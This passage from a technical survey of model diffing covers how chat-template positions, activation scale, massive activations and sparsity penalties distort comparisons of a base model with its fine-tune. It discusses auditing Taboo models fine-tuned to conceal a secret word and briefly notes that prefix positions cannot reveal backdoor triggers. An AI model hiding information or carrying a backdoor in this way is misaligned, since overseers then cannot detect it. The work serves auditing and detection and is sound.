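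Treating the copies as separate observations produces false precision. Apart from rounding, the difference does not vary across prompts, so a confidence interval computed over prompts has zero width. The length of the average δ divided by the average length of δ elsewhere indicates how much the differences cancel. At a prefix position this ratio is always 1, even if fine-tuning moved the activation in a direction unrelated to the trained behaviour.

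Prefix positions can also dominate an average taken over many tokens. Suppose an auditor collects δ at one prefix position and one text position for each of 10,000 prompts, and every difference has length 1. If the differences at the text position point in independent random directions, their average has length of about 0.01. The average over both positions has length of about 0.5 and points almost exactly along the prefix difference.

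Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran into this problem when they adapted an existing auditing procedure to Qwen2.5-7B. The procedure gave a language-model agent descriptions of δ at the first 11 token positions of each of 20 prompts. Qwen's template starts with a default system prompt, so those 11 tokens are always the same, and the agent would have received descriptions of the same vectors for all 20 prompts. The researchers switched to descriptions taken from the whole sequence.

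To check whether a prefix difference is typical, an auditor has to vary the system prompt or compare several fine-tunes that share a training method. Adding more user prompts does not help. Varying the system prompt still leaves the BOS token and the system header unchanged, because they come before it.

### Which format to give a base model

If the original model is a chat model, both models can normally process the same template. If it is a base model, the auditor must give it the template anyway, use plain text, or replace the template's markers with familiar tokens.

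Minder and colleagues used the chat template unchanged for Gemma 2 2B. Because some template tokens had very different embeddings in two Llama 3 models, they replaced the start-of-header marker in those models with a double line break, and both the end-of-header and end-of-turn markers with four hash signs. Each substitute is a single token, so the positions still line up.

Write $T(x)$ for the user's text $x$ in its chat template and $F(x)$ for the same text in whatever format the original model receives. At a token that both versions contain,

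$$h^{\mathrm{ft}}(T(x)) - h^{\mathrm{orig}}(F(x)) = \underbrace{h^{\mathrm{ft}}(T(x)) - h^{\mathrm{ft}}(F(x))}_{\text{effect of format}} + \underbrace{h^{\mathrm{ft}}(F(x)) - h^{\mathrm{orig}}(F(x))}_{\text{difference between models}}.$$

The first part compares the fine-tuned model with itself, so it can be large even if fine-tuning changed nothing. It is zero when both models receive the same input.

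| Input | What it adds to δ | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Template for both models | The base model's response to markers it may not know | Nothing, since every position has a counterpart |
| Plain text for both | The chat model's response to text outside its format | Template positions and behaviour that needs the template |
| Template for the chat model, plain text for the base model | The effect of the template on all later tokens | Template positions, which have no counterpart |
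| Substitute markers for the base model only | The difference between a marker and its substitute | Distinctions between markers that share a substitute |
| Substitute markers for both | The chat model's response to an unfamiliar format | The trained response to the real markers |

Comparing both models on plain text is cleanest but may miss much of what chat tuning changed. For instance, the two Gemma 2 9B models compared earlier differed much more on instruction prompts than on web text.

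Another option is to repair the markers' embeddings instead of substituting other markers. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding* sets the embedding of each of the three markers to the mean embedding of all other tokens. This prevents the undefined gradients that zeros might cause in training, but the three markers then share one embedding, so the base model still cannot distinguish them. *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds* copies the embeddings from the instruction-tuned version, which keeps the markers distinct and makes δ zero at those tokens before the first layer. However, the base model's layers never learned to use these embeddings. The embeddings also come from the tuning under study, so copying them puts a small part of the fine-tune into the base model.

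If the base model's template markers were trained, the obvious choice is to use the same template for both models. If they were not, as in Llama 3, no format isolates the effect of fine-tuning, and it is safer to compare the models twice, once on plain text and once with substitutes for the markers. A difference that appears at the same message tokens in both comparisons is unlikely to come from the format.

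### Text that templates insert by default

Two models can receive different inputs even when the auditor passes them the same messages. Llama 3.3's template, for example, inserts a date before the system prompt. Blasi Núñez and colleagues left the date tokens out of their measurements so that positions would match across models. The date can still affect the remaining measurements, because later tokens can attend to it. If the software fills in the current date and the auditor runs the two models on different days, every activation after the date may differ for that reason alone.

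Gemma has no system role, so the system prompt goes inside the user's turn. The marker that opens the user's turn therefore comes before the system prompt in Gemma and after it in Qwen and Llama. If a chart of δ by position groups all three markers under the label "user marker", it compares tokens that can attend to the system prompt, in Qwen and Llama, with one that can't, in Gemma.

According to the summary of Han's talk, the tokenizer may add a special token that the template already supplies, and the duplicate is easy to miss in the readable prompt. An extra BOS token in one model's input would shift every later token by one place and could also move a massive activation. *Fishing for Magikarp* reports that the tokenizer in Gemma and Yi split some special tokens for HTML tags into pieces before it could recognize them. Comparing the two lists of token IDs before subtracting activations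 catches all of these errors.

### Template tokens in the crosscoder study

Once the formats match, much of what chat tuning changed appears at template positions. Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder, a dictionary of features called latents that describes the activations of two models at once. Each latent is active on only a few inputs and has one direction in each model. A latent whose direction in the base model has almost zero length may represent something that chat tuning added. In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, their preferred type of crosscoder found 134 such latents. All but one passed latent scaling, a further check that a latent is not also present in the base model.

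Forty per cent of these latents, about 54, had more than half of their activations on template tokens. Template tokens were probably a small minority of the training data, which combined 100 million tokens of web text with 100 million tokens of chat, so this share is far higher than expected by chance. The same share among latents common to both models would be a better baseline than chance, since some features of any chat model may detect the template.

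Other researchers had trained a crosscoder on the same layer of the same models without the chat template, and found fewer candidates. Only 265 of its 16,384 latents (1.6 per cent) had a near-zero direction in the base model, compared with 3,176 of 73,728 (4.3 per cent) in a crosscoder of the same type that Minder and colleagues had trained with the template. Minder and colleagues suggest the missing template and the smaller dictionary as possible reasons. Most of the 3,176 latents were artefacts of this older training method, so the counts are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning changed the model, but they do suggest that the choice of format affects what a comparison finds.

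To test whether template positions matter for behaviour, the researchers replaced the chat model's activations at layer 13 with the base model's everywhere except at template tokens, then ran the chat model's remaining layers. On 512 chat exchanges, they measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and those of the unmodified chat model, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 over the second to tenth tokens of the response. They left out the first token because the chat model predicts it at a template token, so its divergence would have been close to zero.

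For comparison, the researchers added the top half of the 3,176 latents with the strongest chat-specific scores to the base model's activations at every token, which reduced the divergence on the early tokens by 50 per cent. Restoring only the template tokens reduced it by as much or slightly more. The divergence was more than three times as high on the early tokens as over full responses without any restoration, but only about twice as high with the template tokens restored. The template positions therefore account for a larger share of the difference early in an answer than later on.

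This result does not prove that the template tokens carry information about the particular request. The base model's activations at these tokens may just be poor inputs for the chat model's later layers, in which case almost any typical chat activation would improve the predictions. Restoring the average chat activation at each template token, instead of the actual one, could test this. If that worked equally well, the later layers would need only a signal that a chat is under way. Either way, a substantial part of the difference in behaviour depends on these positions.

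### Where the secret word can be read

Blasi Núñez and colleagues studied narrower fine-tunes and found the most information before the user's message. They used natural language autoencoders, in which one network turns an activation into a short description and another reconstructs the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. The researchers gave these autoencoders δ instead of a single activation.

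They worked with Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each original model, they had 20 Taboo models, which are light fine-tunes that each conceal a different secret word. They used a fixed system prompt and 20 neutral requests, such as one for a bedtime story about a shy robot. None of the requests mentioned the secret word or asked for it. At each position, they generated four descriptions of δ and checked whether any named the secret word.

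Recovery was highest at prefix positions and lowest in the assistant's turn. It peaked at the template tokens around the system prompt in Qwen and Llama, at the template tokens around the user's turn in Gemma 27B, and at the word "a" in the system prompt in Gemma 12B. Inside the user's text, recovery rates were mostly below 30 per cent, but fewer Taboo models had a rate of zero. Descriptions at prefix positions often mentioned hints, secrets or guessing games, but usually at different positions from the secret word.

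The original models were all chat models already, so untrained markers cannot explain why the secret word was readable at the prefix. Mismatched formats cannot explain it either, because both models in each pair processed the same tokens. A more likely explanation is that the word is the same in every conversation, so fine-tuning can store it at positions that are also always the same. The researchers point out that many of the tokens at these positions refer to the model itself, such as "assistant" in the system prompt.

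The rates at prefix positions rest on fewer observations than those inside the user's text, because the 20 requests give identical vectors at each prefix position. Each position therefore provides 20 distinct differences per original model, one for each Taboo model, instead of 400. A single Taboo model can raise or lower the average by 5 percentage points. Some hits are also weak evidence. For Qwen, the word "book" appeared in 40 per cent of the results for Taboo models with other secret words. Most of the other words appeared far more often for the right model than for the wrong ones, which is good evidence that the autoencoder's output reflected the fine-tune.

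The low rates in the assistant's turn are harder to interpret, because the autoencoders may work poorly on some template tokens. In a separate test without fine-tuning, the researchers combined the activations of three words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked how often the description included the word that completes the analogy, here "queen". They ran this test at the word itself and at the template tokens that open the assistant's turn.

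| Position | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 79.8% | 86.5% | 83.5% | 80.7% |
| Opening marker | 53.7% | 73.5% | 84.3% | 92.9% |
| Role name | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Line break | 5.2% | 14.8% | 22.5% | 87.2% |

The autoencoders could barely recover a word at the role name, or at the line break in three of the models, even though it was readable one or two tokens earlier. Failing to find the secret word at those positions is therefore weak evidence that fine-tuning left no trace. This limitation doesn't explain the failure at the opening marker, where the analogies remained readable in every model, or at the line break in Llama.

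Further training of the autoencoder supports the view that some of the information was there but hard to read. When the researchers trained it on differences from two positions inside the user's text for Qwen, recovery also improved at most tokens of the assistant's turn. However, the prompts in this experiment asked for the secret word directly, so the differences probably contained a stronger signal than they would with neutral requests.

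The same experiment shows how little repetition at a prefix position contributes. With 140 prompts and six Taboo models, the two positions in Qwen gave 1,680 training examples. For Gemma 12B, the researchers used the word "a" in the system prompt, which gave 840 examples but only six distinct vectors, one per model. On Taboo models held out of training, the rate of naming the right word, pooled over all positions, rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen and from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma. Having so few distinct vectors to learn from may explain Gemma's smaller gain, though the two models differ in other ways too.

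These recovery rates do not depend on the size of δ, because the autoencoders and the logit lens both rescale every vector to a fixed length. An auditor who ranked positions by raw magnitude might still have missed the positions where the secret word was easiest to read.

### Excluding these positions or reporting them separately

The best argument for excluding fixed positions is that they can determine an average without representing typical text. A one-turn Gemma prompt contains nine template tokens, including the BOS token and the opening of the model's turn. Suppose the relative difference is 0.8 at each of them and 0.2 at each message token. The average is then 0.5 for a nine-token message and about 0.21 for a 900-token one. The fine-tune seems to have changed activations more than twice as much on the short prompt as on the long one, although the difference at each message token is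 the same.

Template tokens may also interfere with methods designed for ordinary text. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) used a dictionary trained only on the Gemma 2 2B base model to look for latents that were more active in the chat model. They could not interpret the results. They list template tokens as one of several possible reasons, another being that the two models may differ too much, but they did not test which was responsible.

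Excluding template tokens would have removed the positions where 40 per cent of the chat-specific latents mainly fire, and those where the Taboo models' secret words were easiest to recover. An auditor can avoid the averaging problem without excluding them, by reporting separate averages for the BOS token, the other prefix positions, the template tokens after the user's message, and the message tokens, and stating how many distinct vectors each average includes. Each prefix position has only one distinct vector, however many prompts the auditor ran.

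A difference at a prefix position can reveal something that the fine-tuned model carries into every conversation, such as a secret word, but not which prompts trigger a backdoor, because the activations there are the same whether or not the trigger follows. An auditor who ranks prompts by the size of δ should therefore exclude the prefix, since it adds the same amount to every prompt's total and, in an average, counts for more in short prompts. The ranking should include the template tokens after the message, because their activations can depend on the trigger.

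Excluding positions is still better than averaging them separately when the original model has no usable activation to subtract. This applies to markers with zero or random embeddings and to template tokens that appear in only one of the two inputs. At these positions, δ mostly measures the missing training or the format mismatch, and so would a separate average.

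## How scale enters crosscoders and other sparse dictionaries

A crosscoder compares two models one latent at a time instead of subtracting one model's activations from the other's. But a difference in scale between the models still affects the result, because researchers decide whether a latent belongs to only one model by comparing the lengths of its two decoder vectors, one for each model.

### How a crosscoder works

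A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations at each token from a few directions in a large dictionary. The crosscoder's input at each token is the two models' activations stacked into one vector. The models in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* have 960 dimensions, so the stacked vector has 1,920 entries. The dictionary has 30,720 latents.

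An encoder computes one strength per latent from the stacked vector:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\mathrm{orig}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{orig}} + e_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\cdot h^{\mathrm{ft}} + b_j\right).$$

Training sets the vectors $e_j$ and the number $b_j$. ReLU turns negative values into zero, which leaves a latent inactive. A decoder then rebuilds each model's activation from the same strengths but with separate directions:

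$$\tilde h^{\mathrm{orig}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{orig}} + b^{\mathrm{orig}}, \qquad \tilde h^{\mathrm{ft}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} + b^{\mathrm{ft}}.$$

If a latent has strength 3 and the decoder vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), it adds (3, 0) to the original model's reconstruction and (3, 3) to the fine-tuned model's. Training makes both reconstructions as accurate as possible while keeping most latents inactive. If only the fine-tuned model represents a concept, the latent for that concept doesn't help reconstruct the original model's activations, so its decoder vector for that model, $d_j^{\mathrm{orig}}$, should shrink to zero.

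### The decoder-length ratio

To classify latents, Minder and colleagues use a ratio that dates from the 2024 paper introducing crosscoders:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1+\frac{\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|-\|d_j^{\mathrm{orig}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|,\|d_j^{\mathrm{orig}}\|\right)}\right).$$

Minder and colleagues' score for comparing a latent's two decoder vectors is 0 if only the original model uses the latent, 0.5 if both vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the fine-tuned model uses it. In their comparison of a base model with its chat version, latents scoring at least 0.9 count as chat-only, those up to 0.1 as base-only and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead divides the length of one vector by the sum of both lengths, as do Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*. The two scores are easy to confuse,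 but a value of 0.9 means that one vector is five times as long as the other in Minder and colleagues' version and nine times as long in the second version.

If fine-tuning adds no concept and only multiplies every activation by $g$, the decoder must account for the change in scale, because both models share the strengths $f_j$. So $d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} = g\,d_j^{\mathrm{orig}}$ for every latent.

| Length ratio $g$ | $\Delta_j$ of every latent | Fine-tuned length over sum |
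|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.25 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

All latents seem to move towards the fine-tuned model, although the change is purely radial and the next module's normalization removes it.

Minder and colleagues saw a shift of this kind in Gemma 2 2B, where the chat model's activations have larger norms than the base model's. They interpret it as the chat model amplifying representations that both models share. The shift was probably modest, since 62,373 of 73,728 latents in one of their crosscoders stayed in the shared range, which would be unlikely if the typical ratio of chat to base norms were much above 1.25.

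A ratio of 1.25 is too small to make an ordinary shared latent look chat-only, but it makes the two cut-offs unequal. Relative to each model's own scale, a latent needs to be only 4 times as strong in the chat model to count as chat-only, but 6.25 times as strong in the base model to count as base-only. This may partly explain why the same crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents and only 5 base-only ones. Chat tuning may also add more concepts than it removes.

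### Scaling the two models jointly or separately

Dividing both models' activations by the same number before training does not change the decoder-length ratio, because both decoder vectors scale by the same factor. Dividing each model's activations by their own typical length removes $g$, so the ratio returns to 0.5 for latents that the two models share equally.

Scaling each model's activations separately also balances the two models' influence on training. If one model's activations are twice as long as the other's, the same proportional error adds four times as much to a squared-error loss, so the crosscoder learns to reconstruct that model's activations more accurately and the other's less accurately.

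However, separate scaling treats every change in length as irrelevant. Suppose the original activations have length 10 and fine-tuning only adds a new component of length 6.6 at right angles to them. The fine-tuned activations then have length 12. Separate scaling shrinks them by a factor of 1.2 relative to the original ones, so every unchanged latent gets a ratio of 0.42 and seems to have weakened.

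The result also depends on how one defines typical length. In Llama 3.2 3B, the measured length is 593 at BOS and about 42 elsewhere, so the root mean square length over a 128-token text is 67, well above that of any ordinary token. If fine-tuning lengthened only the BOS activation by 10 per cent, the root mean square would rise to 71, and separate scaling would make all the other activations look 6 per cent weaker. The median length would stay at about 42.

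### Massive activations in sparse autoencoders

Massive activations, the few enormous entries at a few tokens, also affect dictionaries in ways that no overall scale factor can correct. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text and several random seeds per model. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the model had dimensions, and a TopK rule allowed at most 64 latents to be active at each token.

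Because massive activations always occur in the same few dimensions, one direction accounted for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the activations. This direction is the first principal component, or PC1. Researchers usually judge an SAE by the fraction of variance it leaves unexplained, $U$. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, then

$$U_{\mathrm{total}} = w_1\,U_{\mathrm{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,U_{\mathrm{rest}}.$$

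The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero and the error on the remaining variance was about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the reported error. For Qwen2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but left 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained.

Delisle and Tan then ranked the latents by how much worse the model's predictions became when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as reproduced if an SAE trained from another seed had a latent with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, the most important latents were reproduced less often than randomly chosen ones. About 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 chosen at random.

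They attribute this to the many ways of reconstructing PC1. If PC1 is the horizontal axis, a single latent pointing along it can produce (2, 0), but so can two latents that contribute (1, 1) and (1, −1). TopK limits how many latents are active but not how strongly they activate, so training with different seeds produces different combinations. Setting one of the two latents to zero leaves the other's vertical part uncancelled, which damages the reconstruction and makes the zeroed latent look important. In four models, removing only the part of each top latent that lay outside PC1 did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole latent.

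To avoid the problem, the researchers subtracted the PC1 component from the activations before training and added it back to the SAE's output, a method they call a bypass. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 latents that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Unexplained variance outside PC1 fell in every model, by a relative 0.8 to 33.9 per cent. In three models the researchers examined, an SAE without the bypass used about 63 of its 64 active latents on PC1 at tokens with massive activations.

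The bypass mainly changes which latents rank highest. With or without it, 44 to 68 per cent of all latents recurred in another run. The problem was smaller in the two Gemma 2 models, where 87 and 92 per cent of the top latents recurred without the bypass. Leaving out the first token works only for some models. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B.

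### Output scales in the crosscoder experiment

Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on four pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, with three seeds each. They divided each input by its root mean square length, then used either one scale for both outputs or a separate scale for each. The table shows the percentage of the top 50 latents, this time ranked by their effect on reconstruction, that recurred across seeds.

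| Pair of activations | One output scale | Separate output scales | PC1 bypassed in each input | Random direction bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical copies of layer 12 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 91.3 | 3.3 |
| The same, with PC1 doubled in one copy | 3.7 | 2.0 | 83.0 | 1.3 |
| Layers 12 and 16 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 93.0 | 3.3 |
| Layer 12 at an earlier and the final training step | 2.7 | 2.0 | 93.0 | 1.3 |

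Separate scales made no real difference, because multiplying all of a model's activations by one number leaves PC1's share of the variance unchanged, so PC1 dominates training as much as before. The bypass also reduced the unexplained variance outside PC1, for instance from 36 to 28 per cent for the two training steps.

All the pairs came from one fairly small model, and none consisted of a model and its fine-tune, though the pair of training steps comes closest. But the problem appeared even when the two inputs were identical, so it doesn't depend on how the two sets of activations differ, and there is little reason to expect fine-tunes of similar models not to have it.

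In model diffing, the bypass can hide a real difference between models. When PC1 is doubled in one copy, removing PC1 leaves the two inputs identical apart from scale, because the copies really differ only along PC1. An auditor who uses the bypass should therefore compare the two models' PC1 components separately.

### Chat-only latents that the L1 penalty invents

Crosscoders can also report false differences when neither scale nor massive activations are to blame. The original design keeps latents inactive by adding an L1 penalty to the loss:

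$$\mu\sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^{\mathrm{orig}}\|+\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|\right),$$

where $\mu$ sets how strong the penalty is. Minder and colleagues show that this penalty can make a latent look chat-only even though the base model represents the same concept. They describe two ways in which this happens.

The penalty can erase a weak contribution, an effect called complete shrinkage. In a simplified case, a concept contributes a vector of length $A$ to a model's activation, and the crosscoder reconstructs a length $C$ of it. With a squared error, the loss is $(A-C)^2+\mu C$, which is lowest at $C = A-\mu/2$, or at zero if $A$ is smaller than $\mu/2$. The penalty subtracts the same amount from both models' lengths unless one reaches zero first. If $\mu/2$ is 1 and the concept contributes 3 in the chat model and 1 in the base model, the reconstructed lengths are 2 and 0, and the ratio $\Delta_j$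 rises from 0.83 to 1. The base model's activations still contain the concept, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. Suppose the concept is active with strength 3 and both decoder vectors have length 1. In units of $\mu$, the sparsity penalty is $3\times(1+1)=6$ for a single shared latent and $3\times1+3\times1=6$ for two separate latents. The reconstruction is also the same, so the training loss does not favor the shared latent.

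In their L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction. In about 60 per cent of these pairs, the two latents were mainly active on different texts. In those cases, the two models may represent a concept the same way but use it in different contexts, which would be a real effect of chat tuning.

### Latent scaling

To identify false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues measure how well a latent's chat direction explains each model's actual activations. For model $m$, latent scaling finds the multiplier that gives the smallest squared error over many inputs $x_i$:

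$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\mathrm{ft}} - h^{m}(x_i)\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\cdot h^{m}(x_i)}{\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|^2\,\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

The ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\mathrm{orig}}/\beta_j^{\mathrm{ft}}$ is close to 0 for a latent that only the fine-tuned model uses and close to 1 for one that both models use equally. Suppose a latent with a decoder vector of length 1 has strength 2 on four tokens. The chat model's activations have a component of 2 in the latent's direction on all four tokens, while the base model's have a component of 2 on one token and 0 on the other three. Then $\beta^{\mathrm{ft}}$ is 1, $\beta^{\mathrm{orig}}$ is 0.25, and $\nu$ is 0.25.

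Repeating the calculation with either the base model's reconstruction or its reconstruction error in place of the full activations can show which failure occurred. The missing concept appears in the error after complete shrinkage, and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, because other latents represent it there.

Latent scaling does not correct for a difference in activation scale. If the fine-tuned activations are $g$ times as long, $\beta^{\mathrm{ft}}$ is $g$ times as large, and a fully shared latent has $\nu = 1/g$ instead of 1. Minder and colleagues count a chat-only latent as false if $\nu$ is above 0.6, so with $g$ above 1.67 they would count even a fully shared latent as genuine. Multiplying $\nu$ by $g$ before applying the threshold would prevent this.

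### BatchTopK and the Gemma 2 2B counts

BatchTopK replaces the L1 penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. In a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ largest values of $f_j(\|d_j^{\mathrm{orig}}\|+\|d_j^{\mathrm{ft}}\|)$ and sets all other strengths to zero. The loss no longer penalizes decoder length, so erasing a weak but useful base vector no longer reduces it. Splitting a shared concept also uses up two of the allowed active latents instead of one. Minder and colleagues trained both L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, each with about 100 active latents per token.

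| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only latents by decoder length | 3,176 | 134 |
| Of these, false according to latent scaling | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Latents with $\nu$ below 0.4 among the 3,176 with the highest $\Delta_j$ | 201 | 979 |

BatchTopK therefore removed the false latents and found more latents strongly specific to the chat model. The decoder-length ratio also became useful for prediction. In the experiment described earlier, the higher-ranked half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed half of the gap to the chat model's early predictions, while the lower-ranked half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the higher-ranked half did no better than the lower.

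With L1, false results were even more common for narrower fine-tunes. For a medical fine-tune of Gemma 2 2B's chat version, 235 of 246 apparently new latents were false, and for a reasoning model trained further with reinforcement learning, 58 of 59 were. BatchTopK found no apparently new latents in either case, but that doesn't mean nothing changed. Among the BatchTopK latents with the highest decoder-length ratios, 158 in the medical comparison and 22 in the reasoning comparison had $\nu$ below 0.6.

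Such changes may stay below the cut-off because crosscoder training favours shared latents. A latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers the total loss more than one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving some latents for each model and fixing the other model's decoder vectors at zero, so no length cut-off is needed. In a simulation with known concepts, this design found more of the concepts unique to one model, but usually also produced more false positives.

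### Telling the sparsity artefact from a scale artefact

The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders received activations from the same two models, so a difference in scale between the models cannot explain why the L1 crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only latents and the BatchTopK crosscoder found 134. The training method must account for most of the gap. Delisle and Tan's results independently support this. Their crosscoders produced latents exclusive to one input only when training penalized the sum of the two decoder vectors' lengths, as in the L1 design. They produced none with TopK or with a penalty on the length of the two vectors stacked together.

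However, scale can make the L1 artefact worse. Suppose the fine-tuned activations are 1.5 times as long, so a shared concept contributes a vector of length 1 in the original model and 1.5 in the fine-tuned one. Without a penalty, $\Delta_j$ is 0.67. If the penalty subtracts 1 from each length, they become 0 and 0.5, and $\Delta_j$ is 1. Scaling each model's activations separately would prevent this error, but not latent decoupling, which occurs even when both models have the same scale.

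| Problem | Typical sign | Remedy | Does not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's activations are longer | The ratios of all latents shift together | Separate scaling, or correcting the ratios for $g$ | BatchTopK |
| L1 penalty | Many chat-only latents with high $\nu$ | BatchTopK, or filtering by latent scaling | Separate scaling |
| Massive activations | Top latents differ between seeds | PC1 bypass | Separate scaling |

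The ratio of decoder lengths also depends on the units used. Delisle and Tan convert the decoder vectors back to the original units before computing the ratio. This is a reasonable choice, but it puts any difference in activation length between the models back into the ratio, even if the crosscoder was trained on activations scaled separately for each model.

The remedies can also conflict. In Delisle and Tan's single-model SAEs, the L1 design reproduced 95 to 100 per cent of the top 50 latents in all eight models, while BatchTopK reproduced between 9.5 and 33 per cent in five of them. An L1 penalty favours one latent along PC1 over several that partly cancel, because the cancelling latents need greater total strength. Replacing L1 with BatchTopK to avoid false chat-only latents may therefore make the top latents less reproducible. Adding the PC1 bypass to BatchTopK might solve both problems,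 but Delisle and Tan did not test that combination on a model and its fine-tune.

### Dictionaries trained on differences

A simpler method is to train an SAE directly on δ, often called a diff-SAE:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,\delta + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat\delta = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each latent has only one decoder direction, so there is no ratio of decoder lengths to misread and no shared concept to split between the two models. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's before training removes whatever is identical in both, including a massive activation that fine-tuning left unchanged.

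Dumas and colleagues compared a diff-SAE with a crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B by adding each dictionary's reconstruction of δ to the base model's activations and running the chat model's remaining layers on the result. The diff-SAE closed 88 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions, while the crosscoder closed 60 per cent. A diff-SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 per cent, so the diff-SAE's advantage did not come from a large dictionary.

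The diff-SAE explained 82 per cent of the variance in its training data, compared with 91 per cent for an SAE trained on the chat model's activations. Dumas and colleagues suggest that part of δ may be noise with no effect on behaviour. That is plausible, but the two percentages measure variance in different data, and δ may simply be harder to reconstruct.

*SAE on activation differences*, a preliminary study of the same layer and models, selects latents by their effect on predictions instead of their size. It starts from a token where the two models' predictions differ strongly and estimates how much adding each latent's direction to the base model's activations would reduce the difference. In one example, the base model's early layers fed into the chat model's later ones. After an offer to help with any questions, this hybrid added "or concerns" in 42 per cent of samples. Adding one latent's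 direction reduced this to 2 per cent. The latent appears to suppress the phrase, an effect that would be hard to guess from the length of δ.

Scale still affects training. A diff-SAE usually minimizes the squared error $\sum_t\|\delta_t-\hat\delta_t\|^2$, so a token with a δ ten times as long can contribute a hundred times as much to the loss. Suppose one token in a hundred has a massive activation that shifts by 26, about 1 per cent of its value in Llama 2 7B, and δ has length 2 at the other 99. That one token accounts for 63 per cent of the total squared length, so a dictionary that perfectly reconstructed δ only at that token would seem to explain most of the difference.

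Large differences do more harm to the dictionary when they vary between prompts. At BOS, δ is the same for every prompt, so a single latent can learn it, and the main harm is an inflated score. Large differences that change with the text, such as those at template tokens after the user's message, can take up many latents.

A uniform change in activation length causes another problem. If fine-tuning only made every activation 5 per cent longer, δ would be $0.05\,h^{\mathrm{orig}}$ at every token. The diff-SAE would then learn the original model's concepts at a smaller scale, and tokens with massive activations would dominate its loss as much as they dominate an ordinary SAE's.

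## Ways to correct the size, and what each one breaks

Each distortion described so far has at least one correction. Every correction changes the unit of measurement or discards part of the data, so it can also hide changes that fine-tuning made.

### Dividing by a length

The relative difference, $\|\delta\|/\|h^{\mathrm{orig}}\|$, corrects for the growth of the residual stream with depth and the difference in scale between models. It makes changes at tokens with massive activations look small, and it still includes radial changes, which the next normalization layer removes.

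It also treats the two models unequally. If fine-tuning lengthens an activation from 10 to 100 without turning it, the relative difference is 9, but the opposite change gives only 0.9. A symmetric version divides by the average of the two lengths:

$$r^{\mathrm{sym}} = \frac{2\,\|\delta\|}{\|h^{\mathrm{ft}}\|+\|h^{\mathrm{orig}}\|}.$$

Both changes then give 1.64. The result can never exceed 2, so a single very short activation can't dominate an average. However, large changes give similar results. Lengthening an activation a hundredfold gives 1.96, not much more than lengthening it tenfold.

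Another option is to divide every difference in a layer by the median length of that layer's original activations. This makes layers comparable but doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a layer, so BOS tokens still rank too high.

### Rescaling both activations to a fixed length

Blasi Núñez and colleagues rescale every activation to the length $\sqrt d$ because lengths vary between models, positions and fine-tunes:

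$$N(h) = \sqrt d\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}, \qquad \left\|N(h^{\mathrm{ft}})-N(h^{\mathrm{orig}})\right\| = \sqrt{2d\,(1-c)},$$

where $c$ is again the cosine between the two activations. The rescaling does the same as RMSNorm with all gains set to 1. It removes differences in length at every depth and leaves only the change of direction.

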